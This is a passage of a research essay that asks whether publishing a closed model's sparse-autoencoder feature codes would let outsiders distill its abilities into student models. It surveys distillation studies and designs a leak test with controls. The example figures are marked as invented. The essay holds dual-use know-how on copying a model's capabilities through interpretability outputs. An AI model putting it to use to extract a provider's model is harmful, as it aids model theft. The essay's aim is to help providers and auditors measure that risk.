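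Splicing the new SAEs into GPT-2 also kept its output on web text 1% to 2.6% closer to normal, measured by KL divergence, than splicing in ordinary SAEs did. But with the new SAEs, GPT-2 was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at picking the right name to complete a sentence. In a single test on another small model, Pythia-160M, the new SAEs also didn't make concepts easier to find from a few features. So a provider can't conclude from average loss, or even average probe accuracy, that a particular ability is safe or exposed.

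Using artificial data, Deshpande also required an SAE to protect a chosen family of readouts. This reduced the damage to them by 25%, with no sign of higher reconstruction error. A provider could try the same method to control leakage, protecting the readouts that auditors need and leaving the error in commercially valuable ones. This would work best against outsiders who use codes as input. Student models would lose hints but could still learn the valuable abilities from text.

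### Noise or knowledge

Leaving out what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can help or hurt a student, depending on how much of it is noise. Tack and colleagues blamed noise for the weaker results of raw activations in CoCoMix.

Gao and colleagues proposed unstructured noise as one reason for the floor in their scaling law. Engels and colleagues looked for this noise by splitting the reconstruction error into a part that a linear map could predict and a remainder. New SAEs reconstructed the remainder less well than the predictable part, and the features they learned from it were less interpretable. This suggests that the remainder contains fewer undiscovered features, but not that it is all noise.

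Inserting each of the two parts of the error into the model separately raised the loss in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't show that both parts contain knowledge, because almost any disturbance of an activation raises the loss. Earlier work had found that SAE errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, but later studies found no such difference when the comparison error pointed from one real activation towards another. Splice-in tests alone therefore can't distinguish the effect of losing knowledge from the effect of giving the next layer an unusual activation.

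A direction's variance doesn't show how much it affects the output. In one model described by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary SAE devoted 593 features to a high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the output used only two. A student trained on the ordinary SAE's codes would waste effort on those 593 features, so codes can preserve noise as well as remove it.

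The other example is a small component of the activation that is closely tied to words the model might write. It made up only 6% to 7% of the variance in the representations of concepts. But when researchers swapped it between two concepts, the model's top five answers included the new concept 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. An SAE that explains 93% of the variance could in principle miss all of that component, though the researchers didn't test whether real SAEs do.

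The evidence is strong enough to rank some abilities by how well SAE codes preserve them. Everyday prediction of common text is preserved best, since splicing in the Gemma SAE raises loss by only about 0.1 nats. Broad categories such as toxicity are also preserved. More is lost on tasks that need exact information or a skill that the SAE's training text rarely called for, as with the image questions, the name test and chess strategy. Backtracking is the best candidate for a valuable ability that ordinary codes mostly leave out, while the evidence that they also leave out rare factual knowledge comes from artificial data and from how SAEs allocate their features.

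All of these experiments test either a teacher running on SAE reconstructions or a model that reads SAE feature activations, so they don't directly measure what a student loses. Measuring that would require training one student on reconstructed activations and another on the originals, then comparing them on rare facts and long reasoning. A third student, trained on the originals plus random noise as large as the SAE's error, would show whether any difference came from the missing content or only from a less accurate target.

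## Whether the target carries over to a different size, family or tokenizer

When a teacher is closed, a student trained outside its lab will rarely have the same width, weights and tokenizer. The student may be too narrow to hold all the features in the teacher's codes, arrange its activations differently, or split text into different tokens. Retraining the SAE on the same teacher would also produce a different list of features.

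### Students narrower than the teacher

Sarkar and Deka argue that a student's width limits how much it can learn from a teacher, whatever the training method. Superposition lets a residual stream hold more features than it has dimensions, but only up to a maximum. They take this maximum from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements. If each feature is off on a fraction $\alpha$ of tokens, one dimension has room for

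$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

features. In layer 12 of Pythia-410M, the average feature is off on 99.24% of tokens, which gives about 27 features per dimension. The layer has about 28,700 live features, so a student needs about 1,065 dimensions to hold them all. A student below this critical width has to drop some. If it keeps the most important ones, the total importance of the rest sets a minimum loss.

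To test this, they trained five students on Pythia-410M's output probabilities. All five had the teacher's 24 layers.

| Student width | Features it has room for | Loss (nats per token) | Loss above the widest student's | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
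| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

The predictions include a scaling factor of 8.97, which Sarkar and Deka fitted to these same students. The predicted order is correct, but almost any theory would predict it, because the narrowest student has 18 million parameters and the widest has 405 million. The experiment can't separate the effect of width from that of parameter count. At width 768, the formula predicts only about a fifth of the extra loss.

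A power law fitted to the same five students matches them slightly better than the formula does, but gives a different forecast. For a student of width 2,048, the power law predicts a loss of about 0.45, whereas the formula predicts no improvement on 0.586. Training that student would help decide between them.

The 0.586 baseline may mostly reflect short training, although Sarkar and Deka treat it as an architectural baseline that extra width can't reduce. The widest student has exactly the teacher's shape, so copying the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. It trained on about 490 million tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia-410M itself. The narrowest student was also still improving, as another 10,000 steps lowered its loss by 2.8%.

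The evidence from toy models is hard to interpret. The abstract reports a median accuracy above 93%, but the body gives 93.9% as the mean absolute percentage error, which would mean that predictions were off by nearly the full true value on average. The body also states that the formula systematically overestimates the loss. The correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual losses shows that the formula ranks students well, but it doesn't show that the predicted values are accurate.

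The formula has a consequence for codes that is easier to see after some algebra. If $F$ features are live and $k$ are active on an average token, then $1-\alpha = k/F$, and the critical width becomes

$$\frac{F}{g(\alpha)} = k\,\ln\frac{F}{k}$$

The critical width depends mostly on $k$, the number of active features per token. Whoever trains the SAE can largely choose $k$, so the critical width can't be a property of the teacher alone. Sarkar and Deka's SAE had about 218 active features per token. An SAE with as many live features but only 64 active per token would put the same teacher's critical width at about 390.

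The formula may still be a fair guide to how wide a student must be to hold a published code. For the earlier frontier-sized example, with 16.8 million features and 128 active, it gives about 1,500 dimensions, less than a tenth of the teacher's 16,384. Many small open models are wider than that, so a provider can't rely on width for protection. But a small model with room for a feature may still lack the layers or weights to compute it, for example to work out which line of a program will crash.

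Probes could still detect broad concepts in the narrowest student. Sarkar and Deka trained probes for six of them, including French, legal and medical text. By their formula, the student of width 128 had dropped 88% of the features, yet its probe accuracies differed from the teacher's by only 1.3 points on average. This is weak evidence that the student learned these concepts from the teacher, because most of them are recognizable from the words alone. A small model trained without a teacher might have done as well.

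### Coordinates and names

Raw activations have no fixed coordinates, because the weights that read them can be adjusted to cancel a rotation. In the hand-worked example, a quarter turn could change the activation from (3, 0.2, −2) to (2, 0.2, 3) without changing the model's output. A loss on raw activations would still give a squared error of 26 between the two versions, about twice the activation's squared length. Han measured this effect on one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a random rotation raised the squared difference from zero to about 700,000 per input.

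Named features remove most of this ambiguity. An SAE for the rotated model would have rotated directions, with French text at (0, 0, 1) and legal language at (1, 0, 0), but their scores would still be 3.0 and 2.0, so the code would be the same. A student with a prediction head can learn this code without adopting the teacher's coordinates. The SAE's feature numbering is also arbitrary, but the head learns whichever numbering the provider uses.

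However, matching the teacher's internal geometry doesn't restore the student's ability, even when most of the student is intact. The earlier test reset every layer. In a milder version, Han reset 40% of the middle layers in a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained the copy on the same similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotation and scale. CKA reached 0.998 out of 1, but perplexity was 742 times the original's. When Han added a loss on the output probabilities, perplexity came within 1% of the original's.

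The comparison favours matching outputs, because Han matched activations only at the last token of each text but matched output probabilities at every token. When Han matched the probabilities only at the last token, perplexity stayed more than 700 times too high, about as bad as with CKA. Han's explanation is still convincing. Any rotation of the right activations gets a perfect CKA score, but the layers that take them as input depend on one particular rotation.

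Han didn't test SAE codes, which are more specific than CKA and which a provider could release for every token. But a loss on codes gives no gradient to the layers after the one where it is applied, so a student trained on codes alone would probably fail in the same way. An outsider would add a next-token loss, as Tack and colleagues did, and the codes would then have to improve the student beyond what that loss achieves alone.

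In Han's tests, an internal target gave no improvement over output probabilities alone. For the student with every layer reset, adding centered kernel alignment (CKA) to the loss on output probabilities lowered agreement with the teacher's most likely token from 99% to 92%. Tack and colleagues did see a gain from feature activations in CoCoMix, but their students had no output probabilities from the teacher. An outsider who already has those probabilities may therefore gain less from feature activations than CoCoMix suggests.

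Han also found that a student copies its teacher only on the kind of text it trains on, so it matters who chooses the prompts. This result probably applies to any target. A damaged copy of Llama 3.1 8B recovered its normal perplexity on the kind of text it trained on, but its perplexity on other text stayed 159 times too high. After Han added such text to the training data, perplexity on it was only 10% too high.

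### Another seed, another dictionary

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different random seed can produce a different list of features for the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs agreed less than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

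Features seem to match less often in wider dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features matched in a dictionary of 512, 87% in one of 4,096 and 55% in one of 32,768, though the widest SAE also had twice as many active features per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that SAEs trained with different seeds often share fewer than half their features.

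*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a model that handles images and text, retrained with a new seed and data order. Features with the same number in both SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. Independent random starts would have scrambled the numbering, so both SAEs probably started from the same existing dictionary. A provider that updates its SAE by starting from the existing dictionary would keep old and new codes compatible.

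Few features may survive repeated retraining. Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B seven times in a row. After each run, they selected the features that mattered most for predicting the next token and copied their encoder directions into the next SAE. Even so, only 197 features were in both of the last two selections. They selected only from the general features in the smallest nested dictionary, so the count leaves out useful specialised ones.

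Much of what a student learns from the naming loss therefore depends on the SAE's random seed. This may do less harm than you would expect from the percentages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that groups of unstable features reflect structure that reappears in other runs, even though each feature matters little by itself.

Suppose the teacher represents a concept in a plane. One SAE might have features at 0°, 120° and 240° in that plane, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a matching test with a strict threshold would find no shared features. But both sets span the same plane, and a student could learn about it from either.

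A provider therefore can't treat seed instability as protection, though it does make single experiments less reliable. Tack and colleagues used one SAE for GPT-2, so the 21.5% saving could be larger or smaller with an SAE trained from another seed.

### Features in other kinds of model

If a student from another family develops roughly the same features on its own, its prediction head only has to map those features to the teacher's SAE activations. The activations would be easy to learn, but the student would gain little from learning them. They would be most useful where the student lacks a feature but could learn it.

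Compressed models are the easiest case. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights from the attention and feed-forward layers of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE trained on the original model still explained 86.7% of the variance in the compressed model's residual stream, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the compressed model. The gap was wider for the output of a feed-forward block, at 63% against 75%. But the compressed model keeps the other half of those weights unchanged, so its activations use the same coordinates as the original's. Making a student this way requires access to the teacher's weights.

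In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared features from Pythia-70m, a transformer that can look back at every earlier token, and Mamba-130m, a state-space model that compresses earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size. They recorded where each feature fired over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, then found the Pythia feature that best matched each Mamba feature. They scored each match by dividing the number of tokens on which both features fired by the number on which at least one did.

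Nagaraj and colleagues describe 99.98% of Mamba's features as strongly aligned with Pythia's, but that figure depends on a threshold of 0.35, which they chose after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. Even the highest score, 0.41, means that two features that fire equally often coincide on only about 58% of each one's firings. Chance could also produce scores above the threshold, since two unrelated features that each fire on 55% of tokens would score 0.38. Nagaraj and colleagues leave a random baseline to future work. *Towards Universality*, an earlier comparison of Mamba and Pythia that they cite, also found broad similarity, using correlations between feature strengths.

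The study weakly supports the idea that a student from another family would already have the teacher's features. It doesn't test the effect of a different tokenizer, because both models split text the same way.

### When two tokenizers split a word differently

The provider's codes describe the teacher's tokens. Suppose the teacher splits "subpoenas" into "sub" and "poenas", while the student splits it into "subpoen" and "as". Suppose also that the teacher's code for "sub" has a word-beginning feature at 1.5, and its code for "poenas" has a legal-language feature at 3.0 and a plural-noun feature at 1.0. An outsider then has to decide which features the student should predict at "subpoen" and which at "as".

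| Alignment rule | Target at "subpoen" | Target at "as" |
|---|---|---|
| Use every teacher token that overlaps | Word beginning, legal language, plural noun | Legal language, plural noun |
| Use the latest teacher token that has already ended | Word beginning | Legal language, plural noun |
| Use only places where both models end a token | None | Legal language, plural noun |

Under the overlap rule, the student has to predict a plural at "subpoen", before it has seen the final "s", so part of the task becomes guessing what comes next. That might not be harmful, since the labels in CoCoMix also depended on the next token, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

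The second rule never requires the student to look ahead, but it applies some labels late. By "subpoen", the student can probably identify the word as legal, and the naming loss would penalise it for doing so. The third rule avoids both problems by skipping some tokens. It is a sensible default because most tokenizers end a token at the end of a word, so nearly every word would keep at least one target.

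No alignment rule helps with features that describe the teacher's tokens. A feature for the fragment "sub" is of little use in training a student that never receives "sub" as a separate token. An outsider could drop such features or match features by meaning. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares features from different layers of one model by the contexts in which they fire most strongly, instead of by their directions. Applying this method to two models with different tokenizers would still require one of the alignment rules, because it compares layers at the same token positions.

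Different tokenizers are a bigger obstacle for logit distillation than for training on codes. If the student's vocabulary has no entry for "poenas", the teacher's probability for that token has no direct counterpart in the student. Han notes that a tokenizer mismatch rules out using the output as a training target. Codes need only an alignment rule, so they could be more useful to an outsider whose student comes from another family. In that case, the fair comparison would be with training on the teacher's text, which works with any tokenizer.

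### What distillation changed inside a student

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026), Yu, Ye and colleagues looked inside student models to see whether distillation gives them new features. They used a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which they trained on maths questions with each of three teachers separately.

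They compared the models with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns one dictionary for several models. It produces a single code for each token and rebuilds each model's activation from that code with a separate decoder. If a feature's vector is much longer in one model's decoder than in the others, the feature belongs mainly to that model. To see how training changed the student, they ran its activations from before and after training through the same crosscoder while holding the teacher's activations fixed.

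| Teacher | Share of the accuracy gap the student closed | Features belonging mainly to the teacher | Frequently used features whose firing rate changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL, 1.5B | 80% | 0 | 98.2% |
| Skywork, 7B | 26% | 42 | 99.6% |
| R1-Distill, 7B | 9% | 30 | 99.4% |

In all three cases, the student learned to use its existing features slightly differently. It gained no new features and took on none of the teacher's. With the JustRL teacher, for example, a feature that responds to the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, which brought it close to the teacher's rate. Many of the features that changed most respond to words like this, which appear where a reasoning model selects its next step.

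The results don't rule out importing features from a teacher. The student improved most with JustRL, but that teacher is a version of the student with further reinforcement learning and had no features of its own. The two larger teachers had features of their own, but the student learned much less from those teachers. With R1-Distill, the student's next-token probabilities barely changed. Each run was also short, at 279 training steps.

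A crosscoder may also overstate how much two models share, because a shared feature takes up less of its limited dictionary than a separate feature for each model. The crosscoders explained about 76% of the variance in the 7B teachers' activations, and some of the unexplained variance could come from features that only the teacher has. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on solutions from a separate, stronger model created new features.

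They also tested whether a change in feature use could improve accuracy by itself. They fine-tuned a different student on 704 solutions from a different teacher and recorded how the student's features changed. They then added the same changes to the activations of a student that had skipped this step, without changing its weights. Its average accuracy on three maths competitions rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had gone through both stages. Applying the changes to the wrong features lowered accuracy to 15.9%.

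So a student can improve by using features it already has at better moments, and a teacher's codes record which features the teacher uses at every token. Codes could therefore help elicit abilities the student already has, even if they add no new ones. They would also identify the 42 or 30 features that the students did not learn from output probabilities, and an outsider could train on those alone. Yu and colleagues trained only on output probabilities, so their experiment doesn't show whether a student could learn those features from codes.

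## Measuring the leak before granting access

A provider can estimate how much its codes would help an outsider by training several copies of a small student, each with a different signal from an open teacher, and counting how many tokens each copy needs to reach the same ability. An independent auditor could run the same test, because it needs only public models and SAEs. CoCoMix covers part of this test, but its teacher was too weak to stand in for a closed model.

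### Setting up the test

The teacher needs a public SAE and should be clearly more capable than the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that for a fixed student and compute budget, ordinary training beats distillation unless the teacher is large enough and trained well enough. Gemma 2 9B with a Gemma Scope SAE would suit a one-billion-parameter student. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with Qwen-Scope would be closer to a frontier model but would need more compute to run. The student should use the teacher's tokenizer so that it can train directly on the teacher's probabilities.

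The tester then uses the same student architecture, text, number of tokens and compute in every version of the training run, or arm. The text should be the teacher's own writing, since paying customers can already collect that. Each arm adds a different signal to the text. The sizes below assume an SAE with 16,384 features and about 100 active per token, similar to the ones Gallifant and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B.

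| Arm | What the student gets besides the text | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing | 0 |
| Probabilities | The twenty likeliest next tokens, with probabilities | 1,000 |
| Indices | The active features | 875 |
| Full code | The active features with 8-bit strengths | 1,675 |
| Raw activation | All 3,584 entries at 16 bits | 57,344 |
| Equal-size projection | 209 random sums of those entries at 8 bits | 1,672 |
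| Probabilities and full code | Both | 2,675 |

A provider that already returns probabilities should look mainly at the last arm, because an outsider would have both the probabilities and the feature activations. The equal-size projection shows whether SAE features leak more than another summary of the same length. If the provider also plans to publish attribution scores, those scores need a separate arm.

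Training the student from scratch gives the cleanest result. A second round should start from a capable open model and include an extra arm trained on feature activations from the student's own SAE, to distinguish abilities the student already had from those it gained from the teacher.

### Controls

A student can improve even when its targets are poorly chosen. In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) trained a three-layer student on a twelve-layer teacher's probabilities and tested whether it could judge how two sentences relate. It scored 63.2%, or 72.5% when it also matched the teacher's activations, with early layers matched to early layers. Matching the layers in reverse order still gave 69.3%, and a random order gave 71.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on giving each layer the right target.

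A leak test needs three controls to separate effects like this from real copying. The simplest is to shuffle the codes so that each token gets another token's code. Each feature then appears as often as before but is unrelated to the text, so any gain must come from the extra loss or the extra parameters.

Another control is to train an SAE on the activations of an untrained teacher, a model with the same architecture but random weights, and give the student its codes. These codes depend on the text but contain nothing the trained teacher learned. A student may still benefit from them. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023), students trained to copy randomly initialised image models ended up with more useful representations than their teachers had.

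The last control keeps the trained teacher but replaces its dictionary with a random one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) build such a dictionary by freezing random decoder directions and training the rest of the SAE as usual, which takes about 12 hours on one GPU. In another version, they freeze the encoder instead. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, SAEs with random parts came close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72).

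A gain from the random dictionary is still a leak, because the activations come from a trained teacher. But it would mean the provider can't reduce the leak much by choosing a different SAE.

### Counting the tokens saved

The main measure is the number of tokens each arm needs to reach the same loss on held-out text. Measuring this takes separate, complete runs of several lengths for each arm, such as 10, 14 and 20 billion tokens, because the point where a single run's loss curve reaches the target is unreliable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, and found that loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. With ten arms and controls and three random seeds, the runs take roughly 5,500 hours on one H100 GPU, excluding tuning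 and running the teacher.

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Signals added to the text | Tokens needed to reach the target loss |
|---|---|
| None | 20 billion |
| Codes | 16 billion |
| Probabilities | 14 billion |
| Probabilities and shuffled codes | 13.8 billion |
| Probabilities and an untrained teacher's codes | 13.6 billion |
| Probabilities and codes | 13 billion |

Codes alone save 4 billion tokens, or 20%. But a provider that already returns probabilities has already given away a saving of 6 billion. Publishing codes as well would save an outsider only 1 billion more:

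$$1 - \frac{13}{14} \approx 7\%$$

The controls shrink this further. An untrained teacher's codes save 0.4 billion tokens, so only 0.6 billion depends on anything the real teacher learned.

Random variation could explain a difference that small. Suppose results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 billion tokens. With three seeds per arm, the difference between the two arms' averages has a standard error of about 0.33 billion, so 0.6 billion is less than two standard errors. With ten seeds per arm, the standard error falls to about 0.18 billion.

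Saving tokens doesn't always save compute. If the codes add 10% to the compute needed to train on each token, 13 billion tokens take as much compute as 14.3 billion would without them, which cancels the saving. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues found in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) that students trained on a teacher's probabilities needed only about a third of the data. But in two of three language-model tests, distillation used compute less efficiently than ordinary training when the compute for running the teacher was included. An outsider would pay for that compute through the provider's prices.

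Average loss can hide a leak in one valuable ability, so the tester should also choose tasks where the teacher is well ahead, such as rare facts or long reasoning. A useful score is the share of the gap that a signal closes:

$$\frac{\text{student with the signal} - \text{student with text only}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student with text only}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 70% and the text-only student 40%. A student trained with probabilities that scores 49% has closed 30% of the gap, and one trained with both probabilities and codes that scores 52% has closed 40%. The codes then close another ten percentage points of the gap, which could matter more to the provider than a 7% reduction in tokens.

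Dividing the gain by the amount of data exposed gives ability per bit. In the example, the student given probabilities trains on 1.75 terabytes of them and saves 6 billion tokens, or 3.4 million per gigabyte. The codes in the combined arm take 2.7 terabytes and save another billion tokens, or about 370,000 per gigabyte. The ratio helps a provider choose between releases, but because storage is cheap, a release with a low ratio can still be unsafe.

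### How one projector reversed a result

Experiments with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, show that a small design choice can change the answer. In *Distillation Dynamics*, Tian, Xu and Li (2025) trained a small image classifier on the output probabilities of a teacher with eight times as many parameters. The student reached 76.99% accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes. They also trained it to match the teacher's last-layer activations, using a projector, a learned map that converts the student's activations to the teacher's width. Accuracy fell to 76.72%.

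In a follow-up, *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) kept the projector in the finished student and fed its output to the classifier. Training on probabilities alone now gave 77.23%, and adding activations raised this to 77.50%, a gain of 0.27 points. Matching activations had previously lowered the score by the same amount.

With a different teacher and no output probabilities, the change looks even larger:

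| Student | Training signal besides the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 74.86% |
| Original | Teacher's activations | 74.52% |
| With projector | None | 75.41% |
| With projector | Teacher's activations | 75.64% |

Someone who compared the last row with the first would credit the teacher with 0.78 points. But the projector gives 0.55 of them without any teacher, which leaves 0.23 for the activations. (A simpler way of matching activations did better, at 76.22%.)

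Tian and colleagues attribute the failure to the student's width. For nearly every image, 61 directions capture 95% of the activity in the first teacher's last layer. But the directions change from image to image, and a single fixed set needs 302 of the teacher's 384 dimensions to capture as much, while the student has only 192.

They also say that the projector gives the student more capacity, but extra capacity can't explain the gain the projector brings when there is no teacher. The projector and the classifier after it are both linear, so a single linear classifier could compute anything the two compute together. The gain must come from how the student trained or how it combined its outputs. When the classifier used a single summary token instead of an average over all patches, the student with the projector scored only 74.60% without a teacher.

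The loss weight could also reverse the result. Adding activations to probabilities gave 77.50% with a weight of 0.3, but a weight of 0.2 gave 77.15%, which is below the score for probabilities alone.

Every arm of a leak test, including the text-only one, should therefore contain the same parts. If the student with codes has a prediction head that feeds back into its later layers, the text-only student needs one too, trained only through the next-token loss. Matching the parameter count isn't enough, because where the parameters are placed can also affect the result. Tian and colleagues also widened just the student's last block, which gave 75.54% without a teacher, while a student with slightly more parameters, spread over all its layers, reached 75.15%.

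### Other ways the test can mislead

A weak teacher can make codes look harmless. The probabilities arm is a good check for this. If probabilities don't beat text alone, the teacher probably adds too little useful information, and a finding that codes don't help would be very weak evidence about a stronger teacher.

Unequal tuning can produce a larger effect than the codes themselves. Wen and colleagues took a widely copied training recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters and changed only the learning rate. The model reached the same loss up to twice as fast. The tester should tune both the learning rate and the weight on the feature loss separately for each arm.

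In one set of experiments, Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned their settings for ordinary training and reused them for distillation, so that any bias would count against distillation. This choice is sensible for showing that distillation works, but in a leak test it would understate the risk.

How much data the student has compared with the teacher also matters. On CIFAR-100, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the teacher's probabilities added 25.5 points of accuracy when the student had a tenth of the teacher's training data, but only 2.1 points when the student had all of that data. A test with a teacher trained on very little text could therefore miss a leak that a frontier model would have.

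The opposite error is possible if the test uses documents from the teacher's training data, because the teacher may have memorised them and its codes could then reveal the next word. The tester should measure loss on documents written after the teacher's training ended.

The tester should repeat the main arms with a second SAE from the same layer, since an SAE trained with another seed would give a different list of features.

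Results from small students may not hold for larger ones. The best optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The benefit of codes could also shrink as students get larger, or it could grow as the teacher gets stronger. Testing three student sizes and two teachers would at least show whether the benefit tends to shrink or grow.

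### What each restriction costs researchers

The same test can compare restrictions on what a provider publishes. For each restriction, the tester measures how many tokens the restricted codes save a student, then gives researchers the same codes and scores their work on a fixed set of tasks. These might include detecting jailbreaks or finding a behaviour deliberately trained into the model.

| Restriction | Change to the leak test | What researchers lose |
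|---|---|---|
| Fewer features | Remove the unlisted features from the student's targets | Problems that the provider didn't think to list |
| No strengths | Use indices only | The difference between strong and weak activity |
| Fixed corpus | Give codes for that text and none for the rest | The ability to test their own prompts |
| Delayed release | Start from the best open model likely to exist by then | Early warning of problems |
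| One list per text | Give the student one set of labels for the whole text | Which token activated a feature |

Feature indices are often still useful without activation strengths, though some features become harder to interpret. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in a small language model that fires mostly on documentation inside Python code. When it fires weakly, it does so on many unrelated kinds of text. A researcher who saw only indices couldn't tell the weak activations from the strong ones. The provider could reduce the problem by leaving out activations below a minimum strength.

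Quirke and colleagues also trained dictionaries whose features could only be on or off. These raised the model's prediction loss more than ordinary dictionaries did. But probes that used a few on/off features scored higher than probes that used ordinary features at three of the four layers tested (66.9 against 60.3 at layer 9, for example), and lower at the first layer (64.5 against 69.4). These dictionaries adapted to the restriction during training, so they may work better than an ordinary SAE whose activation strengths the provider withholds.

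The on/off features that Gallifant and colleagues used are better evidence for publishing one list per text. The researchers added up each feature's strength over all the tokens in a text and marked the feature as on if the total was above 1. Someone using this method needs only the on/off marks, which take at most 16,384 bits per text. Indices for each token of a 1,000-token text would take about 875,000 bits, or 53 times as much.

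These lists beat raw-activation classifiers, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because those classifiers used only the last token's activations. The lists still kept enough information to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, whole-image averages were a poor training target, so one list per text looks like the most promising restriction to test first. A single list would be much less useful to a researcher tracing how a model reached one step in its reasoning.

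Gallifant and colleagues also got good results when they kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token, sometimes slightly better than with the on/off lists. A provider could therefore shorten each token's list and still leave it useful for classification. But a student might also learn most of what it needs from the strongest features, so the leak test needs a separate condition for shorter lists.

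### Using the result

Before seeing the results, a provider should decide how much leakage it will accept. It can put a price on the tokens saved. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the billion tokens in the example would cost an outsider $10,000, a small expense for a serious competitor. The provider should worry much more if a student with codes masters a task that the text-only student never learns, however much text it gets.

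If codes help students of every size little more than what the provider already exposes, on the tasks where the teacher outperforms the student, then fear of copying is a weak reason to refuse them to auditors, though users' privacy could still be a good one. If codes help a lot, the provider can try the restrictions above or let researchers work with full codes only on its own machines. Hurel and colleagues list such "no-export environments" among their controls against model theft. They also say that evidence about specific kinds of access would help separate actual risks from potential ones, and a leak test would provide some of that evidence.

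Finding little leakage in tests on open models doesn't show that it is safe to grant access to a frontier model's feature activations. The frontier model may have abilities that no open teacher has, some of them learned from private data, and its dictionary may be hundreds of times larger. The provider can partly address these differences by running the test privately with its own model as the teacher, but an outside auditor would need access to the activations to do the same.

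Even a private test gives only a lower limit on the leak, because it covers only the losses and students the tester tried. In the image experiments, activation matching looked harmful until someone kept the projector. An outsider who has saved a provider's codes can keep trying new training methods on them for years.
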